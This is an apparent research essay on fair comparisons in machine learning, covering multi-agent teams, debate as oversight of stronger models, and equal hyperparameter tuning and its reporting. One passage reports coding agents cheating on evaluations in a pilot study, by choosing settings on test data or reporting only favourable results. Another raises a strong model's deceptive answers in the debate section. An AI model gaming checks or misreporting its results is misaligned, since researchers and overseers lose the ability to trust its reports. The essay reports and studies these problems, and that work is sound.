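With only 100 tokens, no system could reason usefully. At every higher limit, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best, although debate had nearly matched it by 10,000 tokens.

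Under the same limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini-2.5-Flash produced about 260 tokens of visible reasoning per question on the harder dataset as a single agent, and about 530 as a sequential team. Tran and Kiela therefore added a longer-reasoning baseline, which asks the single agent to identify ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering. This raised the single agent's accuracy from 33.1% to 35.4%, compared with 28.7% for the team. The longer instructions did not consistently help the open-weight models, so researchers should try both versions.

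Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a team passes on. The team computes *M* from *C*, so *M* can't contain more information about the answer:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

An ideal reader of *C* would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of *M*. But real models can lose track of relevant facts in a long or messy text, and a team might extract those facts more reliably. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing tokens in the text at random. The single agent was ahead with 30% replaced, but the sequential team was clearly ahead with 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences reduced the single agent's lead without reversing it.

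Whether a team of agents beats a single agent also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations with matched compute. The effect of a team ranged from an 81% improvement on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, to a 70% loss on planning tasks, where each step depends on the last. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks.

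Yang and Shi tested that 45% rule on simulated customer service. Their team had one agent to talk to the customer, one to operate the database and one to advise on company policy. They capped the team's tokens at four times the 75th percentile of what the single agent used per conversation. The team still did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 combinations of model and type of business, and tied in the other. In the two combinations where the rule clearly predicted that a team would help, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a cap, it at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

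A design fault probably hurt the team's performance. The agent giving orders could not see the definitions of the database tools, and only about a quarter of its orders to change the database were carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi had planned to fix such faults and rerun the experiment, but tried the fix on only a few tasks. Their result is therefore strong evidence against this team but weaker evidence against teams in general.

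Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six systems that automatically design their own teams of agents. The systems mostly lost to a vote over five answers, even when they cost up to ten times as much. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems with GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. But the vote still used only five answers there, so a vote with the same budget might have caught up.

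Jwalapuram and colleagues also built a team of agents by hand for a financial task they had designed to suit teamwork. Ordinary code coordinated the agents, and each agent received only the data it needed. This team beat the automatically designed teams, and with every model shown except GPT-4o it offered a better balance of accuracy and cost than the vote.

### Debate as a way to supervise stronger models

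AI safety researchers study debate for a different purpose, which is to help a weaker judge, perhaps a person, tell whether a stronger model is right. Two copies of the stronger model argue for opposite answers, and the judge picks one. In the usual baseline, consultancy, one model argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges about short stories that only the arguing models could read. These are the judges' accuracies, in per cent, when choosing between two answers:

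| Help given to the judge | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 48 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |

To match debate and consultancy, Khan and colleagues ran both for three rounds and gave the judge at most 900 words to read in each. In both, the arguing model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a scorer chose the most persuasive.

Total compute was not matched. The models wrote 96 versions for a debate's six arguments and 48 for a consultancy's three. Debate arguments were half as long, so the maximum number of words across those versions was equal, but debate took twice as many model calls, each with access to the story and room for private reasoning. The judge without help received no extra compute and no information from the story. Taking a vote over that judge's answers would not have supplied that information, so a fairer baseline would give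 the judge 900 words of relevant quotations without any argument.

Consultancy also has a disadvantage that more compute can't remove. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, whereas in a debate somebody always argues for the right one. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks they tested, but they acknowledge that this disadvantage probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

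Kenton and colleagues' comparison with direct answering, in which the judge answers alone after a short prompt, was less favourable to debate. When the arguing models had an article that the judge could not see, debate did better than the judge alone, but not better than a judge who could read the article. On the other tasks, where everyone had the same information, debate had a small advantage or none, even though it used the extra compute of two stronger models and the judge alone got neither a vote over several answers nor a longer budget.

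Multi-agent debate may do poorly partly because of how the debate is set up. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents competing to win have a reason to mislead the judge, while agents seeking consensus drop useful disagreements too early. The paper proposes a collaborative debate that rewards informative and truthful messages, and this detected errors better than earlier kinds of debate. That result does not show whether any kind of debate beats a vote given the same compute.

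### Safety reasoning and trained behaviour

A test of long safety reasoning needs the same matched baselines. If a model writes 1,000 tokens about the risks of a request before responding, researchers could compare it with a model that writes 1,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning, and with a vote over ten 100-token verdicts. They should also compare the methods at the same rate of refusing harmless requests, because a method could otherwise appear safer just by refusing more requests of every kind.

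Instead of training the model to behave better, developers can also use best-of-*n*, where a scorer picks the safest of several answers. Best-of-*n* also works on a trained model, so a fair comparison would test that model with and without it. Best-of-*n* uses extra compute for every request, while training uses it only once.

Extra samples can also make results worse if the scorer rewards the wrong thing. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, sampling more arguments and choosing the most persuasive one made judges less accurate in consultancy, because it helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. The same method made judges more accurate in debates.

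### What a vote can't supply

Supporters of debate can reply that accuracy for a given budget is the wrong measure, because they want an argument that a judge can check. If a strong model consistently gives a false answer, whether through error or deception, a vote over 100 of its answers will return the same false answer. An opponent in a debate has an incentive to point out the falsehood, and may be able to show the judge a quotation or a step in a calculation that proves the answer false.

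Theoretical work supports this reply by showing that debate can let a limited judge supervise complex tasks accurately. It treats debate as a kind of interactive proof, in which a checker with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover. Kenton and colleagues note that these guarantees apply only once training with the judge's decisions has converged. Their experiments, like most of those by Khan and colleagues, used debaters without such training. The guarantees also depend on what the human does, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is closer to consultancy than to debate.

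Some direct evidence suggests that argument helps a judge catch mistakes. Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether the model's choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, judges were a little less accurate if the model had chosen correctly, but much better at rejecting its answer if it had chosen wrongly. A developer who mainly fears confident errors might therefore prefer debate, even if a vote gives higher average accuracy for the same compute.

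## Is an equal number of trials a fair rule?

An equal number of trials is a good minimum, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The result still depends on the range of settings searched for each method, how long each trial takes, and any tuning done before the count began. Other rules have faults too, and the best choice depends on what the researchers want to find out.

### The case for counting trials

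Readers can check the number of trials much more easily than a claim that both methods were tuned with equal care. An equal number also penalises a method that is hard to tune, because its trials run out before tuning gets near its best settings. Users would have the same trouble tuning it, so the penalty seems reasonable.

In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020) use two imaginary optimizers to argue that comparisons should take tuning into account. The first reaches the lowest loss, but only in a narrow band around its best setting. The second never gets quite as low, but comes close over most of its range. A comparison of best scores favours the first, although someone with only a few trials would probably do better with the second.

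They then tested real optimizers on nine tasks, such as classifying images and judging the sentiment of film reviews. They compared tuning only Adam's learning rate with tuning all four of its main hyperparameters. They also compared tuning SGD's momentum and weight decay with leaving both fixed. To get search ranges that worked across tasks, they ran a wide random search on each task, kept the configurations that performed within 20% of the best, and fitted a distribution to each hyperparameter's values.

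On the classification tasks, tuning fewer hyperparameters gave better average results up to a budget of 16 trials. With more trials, tuning all of them gave better averages on two image datasets for both optimizers, and on the film reviews for Adam. On the regression tasks, tuning the additional hyperparameters helped in only one case. Even at the largest budgets, an unlucky search over all of Adam's hyperparameters did far worse than an equally unlucky search over its learning rate alone.

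Across all nine tasks, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to perform best at every budget. The SGD variants were about 20% behind at small budgets and 10% behind at large ones. Adam with all its hyperparameters tuned ended up 2% to 3% behind.

More recent optimizers also differ in how easy they are to tune. Kasimbeg and colleagues tested 100 configurations each of DiLoCo and AdEMAMix, as well as Muon and NAdamW, on the nine AlgoPerf tasks. A speed of 1 again means finishing exactly at the time limit, and a configuration fails if its average speed is 0.2 or less.

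| Optimizer | Hyperparameters tuned | Configurations that failed (%) | Average speed of the best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1 | 0.79 |
| NAdamW | 3 | 70 | 0.99 |
| Muon | 5 | 71 | 0.93 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 85 | 0.58 |

DiLoCo, which alternates runs of AdamW steps with a larger momentum step, had the highest expected score with up to five trials, but NAdamW and Muon overtook it with more. The number of hyperparameters explains only part of the difference, since NAdamW had the fewest and still failed 70% of the time. A failure rate also depends on how wide a range of values the researchers search.

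### What a count of trials leaves out

The search range can matter as much as the number of trials. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tuned AdamW over two search ranges, one inside the other. Both looked sensible and both contained good settings. With 20 trials each, the narrow range gave better results on all eight tasks. On one image classifier, the typical error rate was 22.0% with the narrow range and 23.6% with the broad one.

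Only about a tenth of the broad range's combinations of learning rate and weight decay fell inside the narrow range, so twenty random trials would put about two there. A range too wide for the number of trials can therefore weaken a baseline even when both methods get the same number of trials.

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, suggest that the search range may be the most important single reason for published optimizer rankings. They also argue that with unlimited tuning, a more general optimizer should never lose to one it can imitate. In the VGG16 experiment by Cooper and colleagues, for example, Adam caught up with SGD once the search included very large values of ε. If Adam loses to SGD with momentum by a wide margin, the search probably excluded such settings or never tried them.

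Teja S and colleagues agree that a more general optimizer can do better with enough tuning, but doubt that ordinary searches tune it well enough. They point out that Choi and colleagues chose search ranges by hand for each dataset, which assumes some knowledge of where the good settings are. With one range for every task, tuning only Adam's learning rate was the safer choice even at large budgets. The two findings are compatible, since a general optimizer can achieve better results when fully tuned and still be a poor choice for someone with 16 trials.

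Counting trials also ignores earlier tuning. When Teja S and colleagues tuned only Adam's learning rate, they took its other settings from the original Adam paper, so their search benefited from the work of Adam's inventors without counting it. For SGD, they fixed momentum and weight decay at values from their own preliminary search, which used mostly the same tasks as the final comparison. They left that preliminary search out of the budget because other people could reuse its results.

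New methods can also benefit from earlier tuning that a count of trials leaves out. Dahl and colleagues imagine researchers who try 1,000 ideas on a few tasks and keep one that works "without much tuning". Trying all those ideas was itself a lot of tuning. Dahl and colleagues don't object to this if the method also works on new tasks, so a good safeguard is to test the new method and the baseline on tasks that nobody used during development.

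Trials can also take very different amounts of computing. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) gave several search methods 24 hours each to tune a small language model. Random search ran an average of 568 trials, while TPE, a method that favours settings similar to those that have worked well so far, ran 317. Random search ran more trials because more than half of them ran out of memory and stopped within 30 seconds.

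Finally, teams may tune for different goals, which can produce false speedups like those that Kaddour and colleagues described. Dahl and colleagues trained an image classifier with AdamW for 187,000 steps and again for 233,000, and got median error rates of 22.7% and 22.6%. A rival that matched the longer run in 20% fewer steps would therefore have done only slightly better than AdamW's own shorter run.

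### Rules that don't count trials

An equal-compute rule gives each method the same total compute, so a method whose trials take twice as long gets half as many. This suits a user with a fixed amount of machine time, but it makes the result depend on the hardware and on how well each method is coded. The choice between counting trials and measuring time doesn't always matter, since Teja S and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they measured their budgets in time.

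An alternative to equal trials is to tune each method until its best result stops improving, but a flat curve is weak evidence that tuning is complete. Suppose a random search has run 50 trials. The best of the first 60 trials is equally likely to be any of them, so the next ten have only a 10/60, or 17%, chance of improving on the best so far. The curve will therefore probably look flat for a while whether or not much better settings exist. This rule also removes the disadvantage of being hard to tune, because a method that needs 500 trials gets 500.

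Comparing methods at their default settings takes the least computing and shows how they perform for someone who will never tune them. But one configuration rarely suits every task. Dahl and colleagues tried 100 configurations of each of four optimizers on eight tasks. Every configuration had at least one task where its score was 17% or more worse than the best for that task.

Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020) compared 15 optimizers in *Descending through a Crowded Valley* and found that trying several at their default settings worked about as well as tuning one. A comparison at defaults is therefore useful to people who can easily switch between methods, but it is less useful for judging which method is best after tuning.

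**Extra tuning for the baseline.** A team can give the baseline more trials than its own method. If the new method gets 10 random trials and the baseline gets 50, an equally good new method would win only one time in six. If the new method still wins, it is hard to attribute the win to unequal tuning, though the measured lead will probably be too small. A loss is difficult to interpret. The extra trials also help little if the baseline's search range is wrong.

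**Tuning by advocates.** Dahl and colleagues point out that the inventors of a method usually control the baselines it has to beat. In a competition, each team tries to make its own entry as good as possible, so each entry is a strong baseline for the others. The results still depend on each team's time and computing resources, and an old method may have no team to enter it.

### Making the tuning procedure part of the method

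Dahl and colleagues argue that researchers can't compare "Adam" with "SGD", because neither is a complete procedure until someone specifies how to choose its settings. They designed the AlgoPerf benchmark to compare complete procedures. Entrants submit code for updating the weights, choosing the order of the data and setting the batch size, but they can't change the model.

Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, describe the first competition, which had two sets of rules. Under the external tuning rules, each team supplied one search range for all tasks. For each task, the organisers drew five configurations from that range and kept the fastest. They did this five times with different random seeds and took the median result. Under the self-tuning rules, each entry got one run per seed and had to do any tuning within that run.

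Distributed Shampoo won under the external-tuning rules, averaging 28% faster than the NAdamW baseline if a missed target counts as a finish at the time limit. It was the fastest entry on only two of the eight tasks but won because it did well on nearly all of them. Schedule-Free AdamW won under the self-tuning rules and was the only entry to beat that baseline, by 8%. It and the external-tuning baseline could both train seven of the tasks, and on those it was about 10% faster, even though the baseline had five configurations to choose from.

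These rules reward methods that are easy to tune, but they don't count all tuning. Teams can experiment as much as they like before they enter, and Dahl and colleagues ran tens of thousands of trials while developing their baselines. To discourage teams from fitting their entries to the known tasks, the organisers also tested entries on altered versions of those tasks. Leaving out the altered tasks would have made only two entries swap places, although including them may have influenced how teams prepared. The competition also took a lot of computing time, with 18 entries requiring about 49,000 hours of scoring on machines with eight graphics processors each.

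A strong entry doesn't always show that the idea behind it works. In AlgoPerf's 2026 round, an AdEMAMix entry came second of 13 under the self-tuning rules. AdEMAMix is meant to improve on AdamW by adding a second, slower average of past gradients. But this entry phased in the slower average over 500,000 steps, and the tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps. The slower average therefore had almost no effect, and the entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. Another entry that did use the slower average came twelfth, with less than half the score. AlgoPerf's rules suit someone who wants a complete procedure to run, but a researcher who wants to know whether the slower average helps still needs a controlled comparison.

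### How many trials are enough?

The best evidence comes from a study of 160,000 training runs by Omi and colleagues, which compared rankings after fewer trials with the ranking after about 200. In the Atari video games, agreement with the 200-trial ranking rose sharply over the first 10 to 25 trials and then stayed fairly high. In the continuous-control tasks, the ranking stabilized more slowly than the scores.

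The number of algorithms may partly explain the difference. The study compared five on the Atari games, which gives 10 pairs to put in order, and ten on the continuous-control tasks, which gives 45. The reference ranking also came from the same search as the smaller budgets, so agreement had to become perfect by the end. That agreement doesn't show that another 200 trials would leave the ranking unchanged.

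Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. That seems sensible when the methods differ clearly and have only a few important settings. When two methods perform similarly, the ranking may still change after 50 trials, and it would be better to report the comparison as inconclusive.

Repeating one configuration with new random seeds does not replace trying other configurations. In 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, scores varied more between configurations than between seeds. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so repeats become more useful once a search has found good settings.

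### Can AI agents make parity cheap?

If an AI agent could tune any baseline overnight, researchers would have little excuse for leaving one poorly tuned. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the best published models from 20 scientific benchmarks and asked them to improve the scores. Each run had eight GPUs for 12 hours. At least one agent improved every benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average gain, at 10.4%.

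Weak tuning doesn't explain most of that gain. The original researchers had already tuned 10 of the 20 baselines. On six benchmarks, Zhong and colleagues also ran the same agent with permission to change only the hyperparameters:

| Benchmark | Had the original researchers tuned the baseline? | Gain with any changes allowed (%, average of four runs) | Gain from tuning alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
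| PFDelta (power networks) | Yes | 47.9 | 4.6 |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Yes | 45.9 | 4.3 |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | Yes | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| TIDMAD (dark matter signals) | No | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| DART-Eval (DNA) | No | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| ATAT (astronomical events) | Yes | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Tuning alone recovered nearly half the gain on the two benchmarks with untuned baselines, but only about a tenth on the top three, whose baselines were already tuned. We should expect this pattern, though six benchmarks are too few to establish it. Even some of the tuned baselines improved by more than 4%, enough to erase a small claimed win.

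The larger gains came from changing the method. On Mars-Bench, for example, the agent replaced the original object detector with a different one. If a team asks an agent only to "improve the baseline", the agent may return a different baseline. For a fair comparison, the team should either limit the agent to tuning or allow the same kinds of changes to both methods.

Agents also need supervision. In a pilot study with the original code and data, they cheated on the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks, for example by using test data to choose settings or by reporting only favourable results. Zhong and colleagues then hid the test data and used separate agents to score the results and audit each run. The auditors found no cheating in the main experiments.

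Agents may not be the best tool for the search itself. In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, each method had 24 hours of training time to tune a language model with about 50 million weights. The score is the model's validation loss, so lower is better:

| How the next trial was chosen | Best loss (average of three searches) |
|---|---|
| CMA-ES, with Claude Opus 4.6 choosing 30% of trials | 0.9739 |
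| TPE | 0.9768 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, editing the training code | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, choosing within a fixed range | 0.9904 |
| No search | about 0.991 |

CMA-ES is a standard search algorithm that learns which combinations of settings tend to work. The gap between TPE and Claude editing code was much smaller than the variation between searches, so the two effectively tied. The hybrid did best, but Ferreira and colleagues didn't count the language model's running time towards the 24 hours. Newer models may do better than the ones in either study.

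To tune both methods equally, a team can already get good results from TPE, which is free and needs no agent. An agent could save more work by getting old code to run, proposing a search range and setting up the same search for both methods. The trials would still need computing time. The 12-hour runs in the study by Zhong and colleagues reserved 96 processor-hours for each attempt at a baseline.

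### Researchers with little compute

Requiring 50 trials for every baseline could shut out researchers who have barely enough compute to train their own method once. Omi and colleagues used nearly a million processor-hours, which few university groups could match. If reviewers insisted on searches of that size, large companies would find it much easier to publish than university groups would.

Giving both methods the same number of trials does not require a large budget. A team that can run 20 trials can give ten to each method and claim only that its own method is better after ten trials. This takes no more trials than running 19 on its own method and one on the baseline, and it supports a narrower claim that readers can trust more.

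Small budgets are also more effective when researchers tune only the settings that matter most. Kasimbeg and colleagues found that the learning rate was consistently among the two most important hyperparameters for the optimizers they tested. But in the continuous-control tasks, Omi and colleagues found that other settings, such as the number of denoising steps in an algorithm that generates actions by diffusion, mattered more for several algorithms.

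Teams can also reuse other people's tuning. Schmidt and colleagues released the results of more than 50,000 runs as tuned baselines, and Omi and colleagues released all of their trained models and settings. These can replace a new search if the task and evaluation are the same.

Omi and colleagues suggest better defaults for new tasks. They pooled the best 10% of trials from each earlier task and took the median of each numerical setting. On 25 tasks left out of this calculation, the typical score was 0.47 with the software library's defaults, 0.70 with the new defaults, and 0.93 after full tuning. The new defaults therefore gave about half the benefit of tuning without any trials on the new task. A team that tunes its own method should still tune a baseline that starts from such defaults, because the remaining 0.23 could easily be larger than the gain the team hopes to report.

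## What should a paper report about tuning, and what do papers report now?

To judge whether a comparison was fair, a reader needs to know how the authors tuned every method, including the baselines. The main machine learning conferences ask for some of this information in their checklists, but none requires authors to report it separately for each method. Authors can describe in detail how they tuned their own method, say nothing about how they tuned the baseline, and still complete the checklist.

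### Seven things to report for every method

| What to report | The false win it can expose |
|---|---|
| The range searched for each hyperparameter, and the best configuration found | The baseline's good settings lay outside its range |
| The number of trials | The new method got 100 tries and the baseline got one |
| The data and metric used to choose the configuration | The authors tuned on the test set, used labels the baseline didn't get, or tuned the baseline for a different goal |
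| The number of random seeds, and whether the score is an average or the highest | The new method had a lucky run |
| Compute for all runs, including failed and exploratory ones | A short final search followed months of uncounted tuning |
| The source of the baseline's code or score | The baseline had a bug, or its score came from a different evaluation |
| Who wrote the prompts, and how many versions they tried | A polished prompt beat a first draft |

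The source of a baseline's code matters because the code can have bugs. Hayler, Flöge and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning*, noticed that a LightGBM baseline in a published benchmark had an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing. Its code gave it only missing values at test time, so any working method would have beaten it.

### A filled-in example

Suppose a team proposes a steering method that makes a model correct users' false statements instead of agreeing with them. The team compares it with prompting and with LoRA, using 200 validation questions and 1,000 test questions. A judge model checks whether each answer corrects the false statement. All figures in this example are invented.

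| | Steering (proposed) | Prompt | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range searched | 15 layers, 8 steering coefficients | 5 wordings | 3 learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001, rank fixed at 8 |
| Trials | 120 | 5 | 3 |
| Best configuration | Layer 17, coefficient 4 | Third wording | Learning rate 0.0001 |
| Training data | 200 good answers and 200 bad ones | None | The same 200 good answers |
| Basis for choosing | Judge's verdicts on validation questions | Judge's verdicts on validation questions | Loss on 20 more good answers |
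| Answers judged during tuning | 24,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Runs behind the test score | Average of 3 | Average of 3 | 1 |
| Compute for these trials (GPU-hours) | 12 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Earlier and failed runs (GPU-hours) | About 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Source of code | The team | The team | Public library |
| Who wrote the prompts | A language model, with two weeks of revisions | One author, in an hour | Same as for steering |
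| Validation score (%) | 81 | 75 | Not measured |
| Test score (%) | 78 | 74 | 71 |

A reviewer who sees the whole table should doubt that steering beats prompting by four points and LoRA by seven, but a paper that printed only the last row would report both claims.

LoRA did best at the highest learning rate tried, so an even higher rate may work better. Lee and colleagues found that LoRA did best on one small model at about six times that rate. The team that compared steering with LoRA also chose LoRA's configuration by its loss, although the final score depends on the judge, and trained it only once. Steering's seven-point lead is therefore weak evidence that it is better than LoRA.

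The prompt was a fairer baseline, but it got only 5 tuning trials, while steering got 120. The reviewer could ask how much the validation scores of the five wordings differed. If they ranged from 66% to 75%, wording changes the score by more than the four-point lead. Testing another 115 prompts would take about 11.5 GPU-hours, less than a third of what the team used on steering before its final search began, so the reviewer could reasonably ask for those tests too.

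Steering's score fell by three points between validation and test, while the prompt's fell by one. The winner's curse would explain the larger fall, but that fall is no reason to discount steering's four-point lead on the test questions. The team can claim that steering, after 120 trials and a lot of earlier work, beat the best of five prompts.

### What the conferences ask for

Of the three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS asks authors for the most detail. In its 2026 checklist, authors state whether the paper specifies details such as "data splits, hyperparameters, how they were chosen, type of optimizer". They should also give the compute for each run and in total, and disclose whether the project "required more compute than the experiments reported in the paper", for example in failed experiments. The checklist mentions baselines only in the item on code, under which authors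 should provide scripts that reproduce the results of "the new proposed method and baselines".

NeurIPS rejects papers that leave out the checklist, but generally not for answering "no" to a question on it. For instance, authors can decline to release code because it is proprietary.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main language processing conferences, has the most specific questions about tuning. Question C2 asks whether authors discussed their set-up, "including hyperparameter search and best-found hyperparameter values". The guidance covers both manual and automatic searches, and asks authors to report any that were stopped early or unsuccessful and to name the dataset they tuned on. Question C1 asks for the compute used in "all experiments, not just the final runs", and C3 asks whether each result is an average, a maximum or a single run.

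None of these three questions mentions baselines. An older checklist in the same field had items for the bounds of each hyperparameter and the number of search trials, but C2 mentions neither.

The other two conferences ask for much less. ICML's 2026 review form for ordinary papers includes the question "are the experiments well-designed?" but has no question about tuning or compute. ICLR's 2027 rules recommend an optional paragraph on reproducibility that only points to details elsewhere in the paper. Neither conference requires reviewers to read appendices, where authors often put their tuning details.

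ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide teaches reviewers to look for unequal tuning, but only through an example, a reprinted review that recommends rejecting a reinforcement learning paper. The reviewer asks how the authors tuned their parameters, and suspects that DQN, the baseline, lost on two simple tasks only because it hadn't been tuned for those tasks. DQN's default settings suit Atari games, and it won on the paper's only Atari game. The reviewer also objects that one experiment used the same step size for every method, which the review says is "not a valid comparison".

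### What authors disclose

Completed checklists are usually not public, but in June 2025 ACL Rolling Review announced that EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, would publish them with accepted papers (*EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). Jinnath and Zhao (*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, 2026) then analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers.

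Authors who answer "no" are supposed to explain why. In the main track, about 45% of these explanations were empty or had no more than ten words. A word count is a crude test, as Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge, because ten words can be enough. They also found that 15.5% of main-track checklists contradicted themselves, for example by saying that the authors had used no datasets, code or models and then that they had documented them. (The paper's abstract gives 6%.)

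Authors did better on the checklist questions about experiments, which include tuning, than on most others. They usually answered "yes", gave fuller explanations when they answered "no", and contradicted themselves in only 2.8% of papers. But a "yes" comes with at most a reference to a section of the paper, and authors often cited the same section for unrelated questions. One checklist had over 40 references to fewer than five sections. Jinnath and Zhao didn't check whether the cited sections answered the questions, and they think reviewers are unlikely to have time to follow such references.

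They also did not count how many papers disclose the tuning of their baselines. Their dataset links most of the answers to the text of the sections cited, so someone could take a random sample of papers with a "yes" answer to C2 and count how many describe a search for the baseline. Until then, the best figures come from narrow fields, such as Lee and colleagues' count of papers on LoRA variants.

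### A benchmark that publishes its tuning budgets

Relational learning makes predictions from databases of linked tables. For example, it can use tables of customers, orders and products to predict whether a customer will stop buying. Hayler and colleagues reviewed nine earlier relational learning methods. Six used different settings for each task, and for three of those six there was no explanation of how the settings were chosen.

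RelGNN was one of the three. Its released models differ in nine hyperparameters, whose values allow more than 25,000 combinations, but neither the paper nor the code shows how many the authors tried. Hayler and colleagues asked about this publicly, but the question was still unresolved when they published.

RelGNN and another method, RelGT, both modify GraphSAGE, a simpler network. The RelGNN and RelGT papers each tuned their own method and compared it with published scores for an untuned GraphSAGE. Hayler and colleagues admit that they also copied baseline scores in a recent paper.

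Their new benchmark, RelArena-α, reruns the methods on 21 tasks and publishes each method's tuning budget. The ratings below are Elo scores, where a 400-point lead means winning on about 91% of tasks.

| Method | Most trials per task | Average running time per task (minutes) | Rating from published results | Rating when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 30 | 14 | 1324 | 1365 |
| GraphSAGE | 4 | 47 | 1691 | 1714 |
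| RelGNN | 10 | 73 | 1949 | 1503 |
| RelGT | 9 | 511 | 1806 | 1605 |
| RDBLearn | 6 | 11 | – | – |
| TabPFN-Rel (online version) | 3 | 76 | 1810 | 1851 |

In the published results, RelGNN was well ahead of GraphSAGE. In the rerun, GraphSAGE beat it on 16 of the 21 tasks with fewer than half as many trials. This doesn't prove that RelGNN's original lead came from tuning. Ten trials may be far too few for a method with so many settings, and Hayler and colleagues had to write their own training code because RelGNN's had not been released. Each method also ran with only one random seed.

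Because the budgets are public, readers can find their weaknesses. Hayler and colleagues chose the numbers of trials to make tuning compute roughly equal, but the average running time varies from 11 to 511 minutes. RelGT took nearly 41 hours on one task, although the benchmark has a 24-hour limit. The times also exclude data preparation, which can take hours. Hayler and colleagues say that how much to tune each method remains unresolved, a question that also arises in the debate over equal trials.

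This version of LightGBM got 30 tuning trials, but it uses only one table and none of the tables linked to it. Tuning cannot make up for the missing information, so a reader needs to know what data a baseline used as well as how many trials it got.

Hayler and colleagues also report each method's score at its default settings. Tuning improved RelGNN's test score on 15 tasks and GraphSAGE's on 14. For the offline version of TabPFN-Rel, it raised the score on eight tasks and lowered it on eight others. A paper that gives both default and tuned scores lets readers see which methods depend on tuning.

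The benchmark comes from Prior Labs, the company that makes TabPFN-Rel, and TabPFN-Rel ranks first among methods tuned under the standard rules. Hayler and colleagues declare this conflict of interest and have released their code so that others can check it. TabPFN-Rel had three trials, the fewest of any tuned method, which is evidence that it didn't win through a longer search. But Prior Labs had already published results on the same tasks in May 2026, and the trial count doesn't include whatever the company learned from that work.

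### What disclosure can't settle

Exploratory tuning is hard to count even for honest authors. A researcher may stop a bad run after two minutes, try a few settings by hand, or pick a range because it worked on a previous project. After a year of such work, nobody could say how many trials the method has had. An estimate of total compute is easier to give, and ACL Rolling Review accepts one when exact figures aren't available.

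Authors may also have reasons to leave things out. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates and some authors gave the same answer to every question. Better papers may justify more "yes" answers, but authors who notice the pattern have little reason to answer "no". The team in the invented example made itself look worse by reporting 40 GPU-hours of earlier runs. If it had left that row blank, a reviewer would have had no way to tell.

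ACL Rolling Review can reject papers for misleading answers, but only if someone notices them. Putting the number of trials beside each score in the main results table would partly help. Reviewers would see it without opening an appendix, and would easily notice if the baseline's number were missing.

### Logs, fixed plans and invitations

The easiest remedy is to release a log of every run. Common software can automatically save each trial's configuration, score and running time. Readers can then draw tuning curves, check whether the best settings lay at the edge of the range, and see how much scores vary across configurations, which Ning and colleagues recommend reporting. Authors can still delete runs or switch off logging, so a log is stronger evidence that the listed runs took place than that there were no others.

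A search plan fixed in advance also guards against adding trials after seeing the results. Suppose two methods are equally good and each gets 20 random trials. The new method wins half the time. If it loses, the team runs 20 more trials on it and compares again. This raises the new method's overall chance of winning to two thirds, because it wins whenever the best of all 60 trials is one of its 40. A dated plan that states the ranges, the number of trials and the metric would expose the extra 20. It can't reveal tuning done before the team wrote the plan.

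Shared software can enforce such a plan. In RelArena-α, a developer submits a search range, and the software picks the configurations, runs them and selects the best one. Developers who want to tune in their own way can instead enter a "system", which appears on a separate leaderboard. Enforcing a plan through software seems more reliable than asking each team to keep to its own, but it works only for tasks that the benchmark covers.

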